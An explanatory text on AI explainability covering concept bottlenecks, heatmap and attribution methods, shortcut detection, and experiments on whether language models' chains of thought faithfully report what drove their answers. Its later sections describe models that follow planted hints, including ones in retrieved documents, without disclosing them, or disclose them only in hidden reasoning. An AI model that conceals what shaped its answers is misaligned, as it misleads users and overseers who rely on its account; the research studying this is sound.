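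Suppose the network gives bone spurs a score of 0.9 and joint narrowing a score of 0.2, and the system then calculates the severity of arthritis:

severity = 0.5 + 1.5 × spurs + 2.0 × narrowing = 2.25

If a radiologist looks at the image and finds no spurs, she can change the spur score from 0.9 to 0, and the severity drops to 0.9. She can read and correct everything after the two scores. But a neural network still produces the scores from the image, so she can't see why the spur score was 0.9.

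The scores can also carry information about things other than the features they are named after. If engineers train both steps together, the network may learn to use small differences in the spur score to pass on other useful information, such as signs of the patient's age. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). The final formula would still be exactly what the system calculates, but the spur score would no longer represent only spurs. Checking the scores against radiologists' labels helps, but a score can agree well with the labels and still carry extra information.

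Language models allow a similar division of work. The model translates a problem into a program or formal rules, and a separate piece of software, called a solver, works out what follows. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for logic puzzles, and *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses it for mathematics and other questions. For the tank with the closed valve, the model might write:

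- pump_pressure = 14
- tank_limit = 10
- relief_path_open = false
- if pump_pressure > tank_limit and relief_path_open = false, then tank_can_burst = true

The solver derives that the tank can burst, and an engineer can check every step between these lines and the conclusion. However, a neural network still does the translation. If it writes "true" for the relief path when the valve is closed according to the maintenance report, the solver will derive a false answer through valid steps. *Logic-LM* sends the solver's error messages back to the language model for repair, which catches badly formed rules but not well-formed rules that misdescribe the plant. The engineer has to compare each line with the report and look for facts that the model never translated. Using a language model to extract three values and ordinary code to apply the ISO 13849 risk graph would divide the work in the same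 way.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often give up readability without gaining accuracy. When the data is a table of meaningful features, she expects a carefully built simple model to be as accurate as a complex one in many cases. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore recommends looking for that model instead of adding explanations to an opaque one.

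The pneumonia studies partly support her. Caruana and colleagues' additive model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted decision trees and 0.846 for a random forest, both of which combine many trees and are hard to read. On a second task, predicting which of 100,823 patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it practically tied with boosted trees (0.783 and 0.784). The researchers were testing their own method, but on patients whose data had not been used to train it. In the 1997 comparison, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other, and one used only nine patient variables.

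One percentage point can matter, however. Among the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, about 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% died. An increase of one point would mean about 13 more deaths in that group. Cooper and colleagues also estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and another model would take about 450,000 patients on average, so their test could easily have missed a difference that mattered. In a later article, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper and others stressed the importance of seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

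The result of a comparison also depends on the measure, and counting only correct answers can favour a more dangerous model. The doctors in the pneumonia project wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. Ambrosino and colleagues found that the rule set with the most correct answers (90%) labelled nearly everyone low-risk, and about 10% of those patients died. A set that met the 99% target was correct for only 45% of patients, because it labelled almost two-thirds of them high-risk.

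Recent results are mixed on whether models that can be read directly are less accurate on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables beat earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Averages over many datasets don't show how large the difference would be at a particular hospital, which would have to compare the models on data from its own patients.

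In the 2026 test of Epic's sepsis model, the new tree-based version outperformed the original logistic regression, but only the new version had been adjusted to each hospital's patients. The test therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from using a less readable kind of model.

Readable models can also become too large to read in full. The rule sets in the pneumonia project contained between 90 and 427 rules, whose weighted votes decided the prediction. The model for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore showed only the six terms that raised each patient's risk most, and acknowledged that this explanation was incomplete. A nurse with ten minutes could inspect any term but would see only a small part of the calculation.

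The case for readability is weaker for images. An additive score built from the brightness of each pixel in a mammogram would be readable but useless, because a lump can appear anywhere in the image. In the concept bottleneck experiments, the models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but made more mistakes identifying birds. Rudin's group has also built networks that compare part of an image with stored examples. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used this method to classify the edges of breast lumps and found no loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary network trained on the same images. A radiologist can see the matching examples, but a neural network still determines which examples count as similar.

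Formal steps can help or hinder a system that works with language. *Logic-LM* was more accurate than the same language models reasoning in ordinary text, but those models date from 2023. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems using formal languages. In 2025, a version of the company's Gemini model solved five of six, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The 2025 result shows that a system can solve hard mathematics problems without formal steps, though a person then has to check the written proof. It doesn't show that formal steps reduce accuracy, because the problems and the models differed between the two years.

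## Scores and heatmaps for deep networks

Most networks that assess images have no steps a person can read, so engineers usually add a trace afterwards through feature attribution. For a table of patient data, this method gives each entry, such as pulse or temperature, a number for its share of the output. For an image, it produces a heatmap. Feature attribution does not change the network or its accuracy, but the trace comes from a separate calculation and is not guaranteed to match what the network did.

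### Gradients and class activation maps

The simplest method measures the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score changes when one input changes slightly. If a braking network's pedestrian score rises by 0.003 when one pixel gets brighter by 0.01, the gradient for that pixel is 0.3. Software computes the gradients for all the pixels at once and colours the pixels with large gradients.

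A gradient describes only tiny changes. If the score is already 0.999, dimming a single pixel hardly affects it, so even pixels on the pedestrian may have gradients near zero. Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, deals with this by starting from a baseline, typically a black image, and brightening it step by step into the real one:

attribution of a pixel = (its brightness − its baseline brightness) × its average gradient along the way

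The attributions add up to the difference between the scores for the real image and the black image. But the first factor is zero for any black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat would stay blank on the heatmap even if the network relied on it.

Class activation maps use the network's later layers instead of its pixels. A convolutional network, long the usual type for images, slides small filters across the picture. Its later layers produce coarse grids called feature maps, each with high values where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, a popular version of the method, weights each feature map by the score's average gradient with respect to it, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

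heat at a position = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

If two feature maps have values of 0.8 and 0.5 at some position and weights of 2.0 and −1.0, the heat there is (2.0 × 0.8) − (1.0 × 0.5), or 1.1. The original class activation maps took the weights directly from the network's final layer, so they worked only for networks with a particular layout.

Many common networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Software then stretches this grid smoothly over the image to make the heatmap. The highlighted area that a doctor sees therefore contains no detail finer than one cell.

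### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they are applied to a model, the players are the input features. Each feature receives the average amount by which it raises the output when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

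The number of features is n, and the sum runs over every set S of features without feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction containing factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Here are two invented models that estimate the risk of sepsis from two signs:

| Signs present | First model | Second model |
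|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Fever only | 10% | 26% |
| Low blood pressure only | 20% | 36% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Suppose a patient has both signs. In the first model, fever adds 8 percentage points if it is counted first (from 2% to 10%) and 40 if it is counted second (from 20% to 60%). Fever therefore gets (8 + 40)/2 = 24 points, and low blood pressure gets (18 + 50)/2 = 34 points. Together they account for the full 58-point rise from 2% to 60%.

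In the second model, fever adds 24 points and low blood pressure adds 34, regardless of their order. A doctor who sees only the attributions cannot tell the two models apart, even though the risk for a patient with fever alone is 10% in the first model and 26% in the second. For the patient with both signs, the estimated risk would drop by 40 points in the first model if the fever went away, but only 24 in the second.

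The difference arises because the two signs interact in the first model. Separately, they add 8 and 18 points, and another 32 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley formula gives half of those 32 points to each sign. The second model is an additive score, so its attributions are its actual terms.

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets, and an image has far too many pixels for an exact calculation. SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, therefore estimates these values from a sample of sets. It replaces the left-out features with values from a baseline such as the training data, and for images it blocks out groups of pixels.

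### A local stand-in model

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network with a simpler model that is meant to be accurate only near one input. The software creates many variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, usually giving more weight to variations close to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the trace.

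If all four rows of the table count equally, the best linear formula for the first sepsis model has coefficients of 24 and 34. It gives risks of −6%, 18%, 28% and 52%, each wrong by 8 percentage points. A linear formula with the same coefficients fits the second model exactly. The error is worth printing next to the coefficients because it distinguishes the two models and the coefficients don't.

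### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ambiguity is a general problem. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

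The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when a feature moves a little from its present value. For example, a doctor might want to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the estimated risk. It rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about.
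- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with straight-line segments outside it. Reasonably large networks of max(0, …) units meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution. Suppose a model predicts risk from temperature alone, the baseline is 37°C, and a patient at 39°C has a predicted risk of 30%. By completeness, the attribution is 30% minus the predicted risk at 37°C. An engineer could change the attribution by altering the model's output at 37°C, without changing its behaviour between 38.5°C and 39.5°C. Two models that predict the same risks at 37°C and 39°C also receive the same attribution, even if the risk rises beyond 39°C in one and falls in the other.

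It follows that any rule for answering such a question from the attributions alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well. Sensitivity and specificity here are the rule's success rates on the least favourable model of each kind. If a rule had at least a 90% chance of detecting watermark use in every network that uses the watermark, it would also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some network that ignores it.

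This result concerns guarantees and doesn't show that attributions mislead people about every network, since training might rarely produce the awkward models that the proof relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables and three collections of small images. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it used single pixels, while a radiologist looks at whole regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

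The researchers instead propose changing the feature and running the model again. Four runs are enough to learn everything about either sepsis model. Testing a ten-pixel watermark takes more runs. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The outputs of many real networks can change faster than that, so these networks would need more runs, but a computer can often do them in minutes, and the result is about the network itself.

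### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image. After each step they made a new heatmap and compared it with the original, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

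In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a heatmap of a medical scan stayed the same after training on shuffled labels, it could not be showing anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed because its pictures hardly changed when all the weights were random. This method discards negative gradients as they travel back through the network, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these pictures by a Grad-CAM heatmap, failed too. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a photograph without any training. These methods produce nearly the same outline of a bird for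 an untrained network as for a trained one, even though the outline looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

The bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmap after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. But the positive and negative signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random. A viewer could easily have missed this, since many heatmaps show only the size of each attribution.

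### Newer methods and networks

Researchers still run this test on new methods and networks, and the results remain uneven. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that detect crop diseases, gives average rank correlations for 40 images of apple plants:

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block before it | 0.37 | 0.81 |
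| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

After the final classifier was made random, the network's answers were meaningless, but the SmoothGrad heatmaps looked much the same. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map comes from the structure of the image. Adebayo and colleagues had seen SmoothGrad maps change substantially in their test with shuffled labels, so a method that passes one test on one network may still fail a different test or fail on a different network.

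Many recent image networks are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and pass information between them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer built to show how much each patch contributes. Its maps changed greatly when the weights were random, as they should. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer for medical images that also has a built-in map. Randomising all its weights gave a less clear result. The new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means identical in pattern, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

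The map fails the test by the first measure but passes by the second. Cosine similarity is the less reliable measure for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, if four patches have heats of 5, 6, 5 and 4 before randomisation and 5, 4, 5 and 6 afterwards, the hottest patch has become the coldest, but the cosine similarity is still 0.96. Anyone who reports that a method passed the test therefore needs to say how they compared the maps.

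Similar heatmaps can also come from different computations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats attribution as a collection of weighted paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures how much two collections differ. This measure separated trained networks from randomised ones even when their heatmaps looked alike.

The test is easy to pass. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, therefore calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites published shortcomings of randomising from the top layer down and uses the test only as a complement to others.

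### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Another way to evaluate a heatmap is to check whether it highlights the place where an expert sees the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) did this for seven attribution methods and ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference standard. Other radiologists outlined the same images independently, which showed how closely experts agree. The main comparison used only images where the network had correctly detected the finding, so that its missed findings would not count against the heatmaps.

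The researchers measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's hottest point, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best heatmap method, but in the July 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

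Results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56% better. The network detected support devices such as tubes very well (AUROC 0.969), yet the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM also did worse when the network was less confident, which is when a doctor would most want the heatmap's help. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, quotes the conclusion that such maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

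These networks date from before 2022, but more recent and much larger ones have not solved the problem. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, trained or fine-tuned 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights. They applied five methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, to three sets of images with outlines. If an outline contained 700 pixels, they took the 700 hottest pixels of the heatmap and counted the share that lay inside it. Pixels picked at random would score roughly the share of the image that the outline covers:

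| Images | Average share of the image inside the outline | Hottest pixels inside the outline, lowest to highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 infection | 18.1% | 20–38% |
| Photographs of cats and dogs | 29.7% | 29–46% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 1.4% | 1–3% |

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The networks detected it fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.87, but even the best combination of network and heatmap method put about 97% of the hottest pixels outside the outline. Larger networks were no better than small ones in most comparisons. Pretraining on other images usually improved accuracy and made the heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them better at locating the pneumothorax.

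Part of the failure comes from the small size of the target. The average pneumothorax outline covered 709 pixels, while one cell of a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024. Size can't explain the COVID-19 results. The outlines there were large and the AUROCs were at least 0.98, but many heatmaps still scored little better than chance.

A poor score has two possible explanations, which call for opposite responses. The heatmap may misrepresent a network that does examine the diseased area, or it may faithfully show that the network uses something else, such as a chest drain inserted to treat a pneumothorax that doctors had already found. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which explanation was correct. A good score would not prove that the heatmap is faithful either, because agreement with an outline measures plausibility. A poor score does show that a doctor can't use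 the heatmap to find the disease.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps revealed

The second explanation has proved correct often enough to make heatmaps valuable. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't what people want the network to recognise. The Lamarr Institute's *Why AI needs to be explainable* describes a network that very accurately classified photographs by whether they contained a train. A heatmap put most of the weight on the rails. Since nearly every train in a photograph stands on rails, the network could score well without recognising trains, but it might report a train on an empty track. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that relied on the pavement could miss somebody on a cycle path.

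Medical images contain similar clues. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify almost without error which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. In their data, about a third of the X-rays from one hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a network could predict the label well by recognising the hospital. Heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place near the edge of the image. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, testing on more data from the same hospitals would not expose this shortcut.

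These discoveries don't depend on heatmaps being faithful in general, because researchers can test on the network whether a highlighted feature matters. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier whose heatmap for a horse highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it reported a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car.

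A heatmap that looks sensible is much weaker evidence that no shortcut exists. Some shortcuts have no location, such as the overall contrast produced by one hospital's scanner. Others lie on top of the diseased area, so a heatmap can highlight the right place even when the model relies on a shortcut. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for complete and linear methods, a zero attribution does not reliably show that the output is insensitive to a feature. Attribution is therefore better suited to finding faults than to certifying that there are none. Researchers also use it for more than inspecting inputs, for example to trace an output to components inside a network.

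### Attributions as supporting safety evidence

Attributions have a similar role in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), a proposal by a nurse and independent researcher for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It is not NHS policy. Two existing NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a log of the hazards that a health IT system might create and a documented case that the remaining risks are acceptable. Both standards assume that software always gives the same output for the same input. Gigiu proposes adding attributions to the log and the case at five stages, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system in use.

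The paper illustrates this with a simulated sepsis alert. A SHAP summary over many patients shows that the model gives a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count but little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer logs a new hazard that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. Engineers then add data and retrain the model, and a second SHAP summary looks more balanced.

The first summary is a reasonable basis for logging a hazard, but the second is a poor basis for closing it, because more balanced attributions don't show that the model now catches the patients it used to miss. The engineers would need to count misses among such patients, and they could also raise the lactate value in test records and check whether the score changes. Gigiu calls attributions "corroborative rather than conclusive" and wants them used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety.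 But the paper also describes them as core safety evidence rather than supplementary, which is a stronger claim than the experiments on attribution methods support. It also proposes that clinicians review the traces, although only experiments with clinicians can show whether that improves their decisions.

Gigiu's proposal for monitoring is sounder. Hospitals would track attributions over time and investigate any shift, which may mean that the model or the patients have changed. Stable attributions are weaker evidence that nothing has changed. If an update turned the first sepsis model in the earlier table into the second, patients with both signs would still get 24 points for fever and 34 for low blood pressure. Attributions would change only for patients with one sign, rising from 8 points to 24 for those with fever alone.

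## Experiments on written chains of reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text looks like the trace that assessors want. Given the record of a patient with a fever, a model may write that the pulse is 118 and the lactate is high, that these signs suggest sepsis, and that the patient needs antibiotics within the hour. Unlike a heatmap, the text contains reasons, and a doctor can check each one against the record. Because the text comes before the answer, it also seems to show how the model reached it.

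A language model's written chain of reasoning is an output of the network, just as its answer is. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network processes everything written so far and computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. MYCIN printed the rule it had just run, but when a language model prints "these signs suggest sepsis", no line of the program corresponds to that sentence, and the computation that produced it is as hard to follow as the computation that produced the answer.

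The text isn't mere decoration either, because every later token depends on it. If x is the prompt, c the chain of thought and y the answer, then

c depends on x

y depends on x and c

The patient's record can therefore influence the answer directly, through the written reasons, or both. Reading the reasons doesn't show how much of the influence was direct, so researchers change the prompt or the reasons and see what happens to the answer.

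### Four demands on the text

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to count as a faithful explanation. In one example, a model must find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

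- Causal relevance: each step must matter to the answer. If a tester replaces a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the answer must result from the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copies the 32 without mentioning it, the written calculation isn't the real reason for the answer.
- Completeness: the text must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal computation.
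- Soundness: the steps must meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three demands, since a faithful account can describe bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also call all four demands jointly necessary.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question about a patient with chest pain and picks C, a blood clot in the lung. A tester asks again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, pneumonia. The model now picks B. Its written reasoning cites the patient's cough and temperature but doesn't mention the professor. The professor's opinion was the only addition to the question, so it probably changed the answer, but a doctor who read the reasoning would not find out.

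In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint, arranging the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the test question too, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

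In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. People still often quote these figures, but both models have since had several successors.

### Changing the steps

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran experiments on Claude models in which they changed the model's written reasoning, rather than the prompt as in hint tests. Suppose a model has to work out a dose of syrup for a child who weighs 12 kg. It writes that the dose is 15 mg per kg, that the child needs 180 mg, and that the syrup contains 24 mg per ml, so the answer is 7.5 ml. A tester can cut the reasoning off after the first step and ask for the answer at once, or change 180 mg to 280 mg and let the model continue. If the answer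 becomes 11.7 ml, the model used the written number. If it stays at 7.5 ml, the model must have got the answer some other way, perhaps by redoing the calculation from the prompt.

Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of changing a model's written reasoning varied a lot from task to task. Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after testers deleted the step 144 = 12 × 12. A network may have several routes to the same answer, so removing one may not change the answer.

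A change in the answer after the text is edited is also hard to interpret. The edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change because the input is strange rather than because the edited step was important. A cautious tester therefore also rewords the text without changing its meaning, and counts only the additional effect of changing the meaning.

Models sometimes make such mistakes without any intervention, as Iván Arcuschin and colleagues documented in 2025. In the triangle problem, a model might calculate the third side as 16 cm and then, a few lines later, add it as 13 cm. The final answer of 30 cm is correct, but it does not follow from the written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues also found solutions to competition mathematics problems that contained nonsensical leaps but still reached the right answer.

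A careful reader without access to the model can spot an error of this kind, but not an omitted hint or a shortcut that produces the same answer as the written method. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find the shortcut, and measurements made there sometimes contradict the text.

### Measurements on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer itself in an earlier conversation, and a claim that somebody had obtained the answer key through unauthorised access.

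The five text hints led models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It found that 69.7% did overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights hardly predicted the rate. For example, the rates for two models with 32 billion weights were 56.3% and 81.0%.

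How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. The two lower rates are a concern for medical use, where a record often contains a referring doctor's opinion or an earlier diagnosis.

Some of the unacknowledged hints may have had no influence. A model that is unsure about a hard question can change its answer by chance on a second attempt, and will sometimes choose the hinted option. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the study can't show how often this happened. The settings kept random variation low, which should have limited the problem.

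The share of texts classified as acknowledging the hint depended heavily on the method used to judge them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 texts. A search for key phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also checked the texts without a key phrase, the figure rose to 82.6%. The third method, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, gave 69.7%. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%.

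The gap arises mainly because the methods look for different things. Suppose a text begins "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then gives three clinical reasons for B. A phrase search would count the mention, but a stricter judge might reject it for not presenting the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Model rankings also varied by method. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young didn't have people label the texts, so it is not known which method was closest to a careful human reading. The panel was also given only the first 4,000 characters of each text, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median text of the wordiest model was 3,818 tokens long.

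*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. This seems much worse than the previous result, but the figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so had little reason to mention it.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how far these choices matter. They include a figure from James Chua and Owain Evans, who ran their own hint tests in 2025:

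| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Cases counted | How the mention was detected | Share mentioning the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Answer followed the hint | Language model | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer followed the hint | Language model | 59% |
| Young | Answer followed the hint | Key phrases | 91.6% |
| Young | Answer followed the hint | Key phrases, then panel | 94.8% |
| Young | Answer followed the hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% |
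| Mehta | All trials | Key phrases | 32.3% |

Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and the model available online may have changed between the two tests. The table therefore can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 became more open about hints. A buyer who sees a single percentage for a model should ask which hints the testers used, which cases they counted and who or what did the judging.

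Telling a model to report hints doesn't solve the problem. When Mehta's prompt explicitly asked for this, all the responses mentioned the hint, but 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint also reported one, and accuracy dropped by 15.9 percentage points. Some of the false reports may be an artefact of the phrase search, which looked for words such as "hint" and might have counted "I found no hints". When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of replies. This is weak evidence that the hint had affected the original answer, because the question was leading and the models could read the hint again.

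#### What users see

Many reasoning models produce two texts, a long chain of thought and a shorter answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer:

| Hint words appear in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Only the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only the answer | 0.5% |
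| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B is the extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", so some matches are probably accidental. Even so, a hospital that stores only the answers would lose most of the evidence that a hint had influenced them.

#### Hints that arrive in documents

A medical assistant may look up notes, emails and test results by itself, so a misleading cue can come from those records as well as from the person asking the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared cues in the user's message with cues in the result of a search that the model seemed to have run. They tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One task concerned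 a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The cue was either a short summary of the user's political views or raw material, such as emails, from which a model could infer them.

Among answers that matched the user's views, the team counted how often the text stated the decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a search result than when it came from a user's message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views.

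A second judge from another company gave higher rates for every model, but the main findings were the same. Comparisons that use the same judge throughout therefore seem more reliable than the percentages. Another weakness of the tests is that only 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, and with two sides to choose from, some would have done so by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by keeping only questions on which the model had taken no firm side without the cue.

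### False or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests measure whether a model's explanation is complete, and that people have mistaken omissions for evidence that it is false. A network computes along many paths at once, and a paragraph of text has to leave most of them out. If a model mentions the cough and the temperature but not the professor's hint, its account may still be true.

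Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result, with three small models failing to mention a hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answers. They then replaced the whole chain of thought in those cases with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Where it changed, the chain of thought had contributed to the original answer even though it omitted the hint.

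Another experiment tested whether models would mention the hint if they got more attempts. The researchers generated 128 texts per question, kept the n texts that ended in the hinted answer, and counted the c texts among them that mentioned the hint. The chance that a random selection of k texts includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one of the models at k = 16, while the others stayed below 50%. For hints in formatting tags or marked with black squares, it hardly rose at all.

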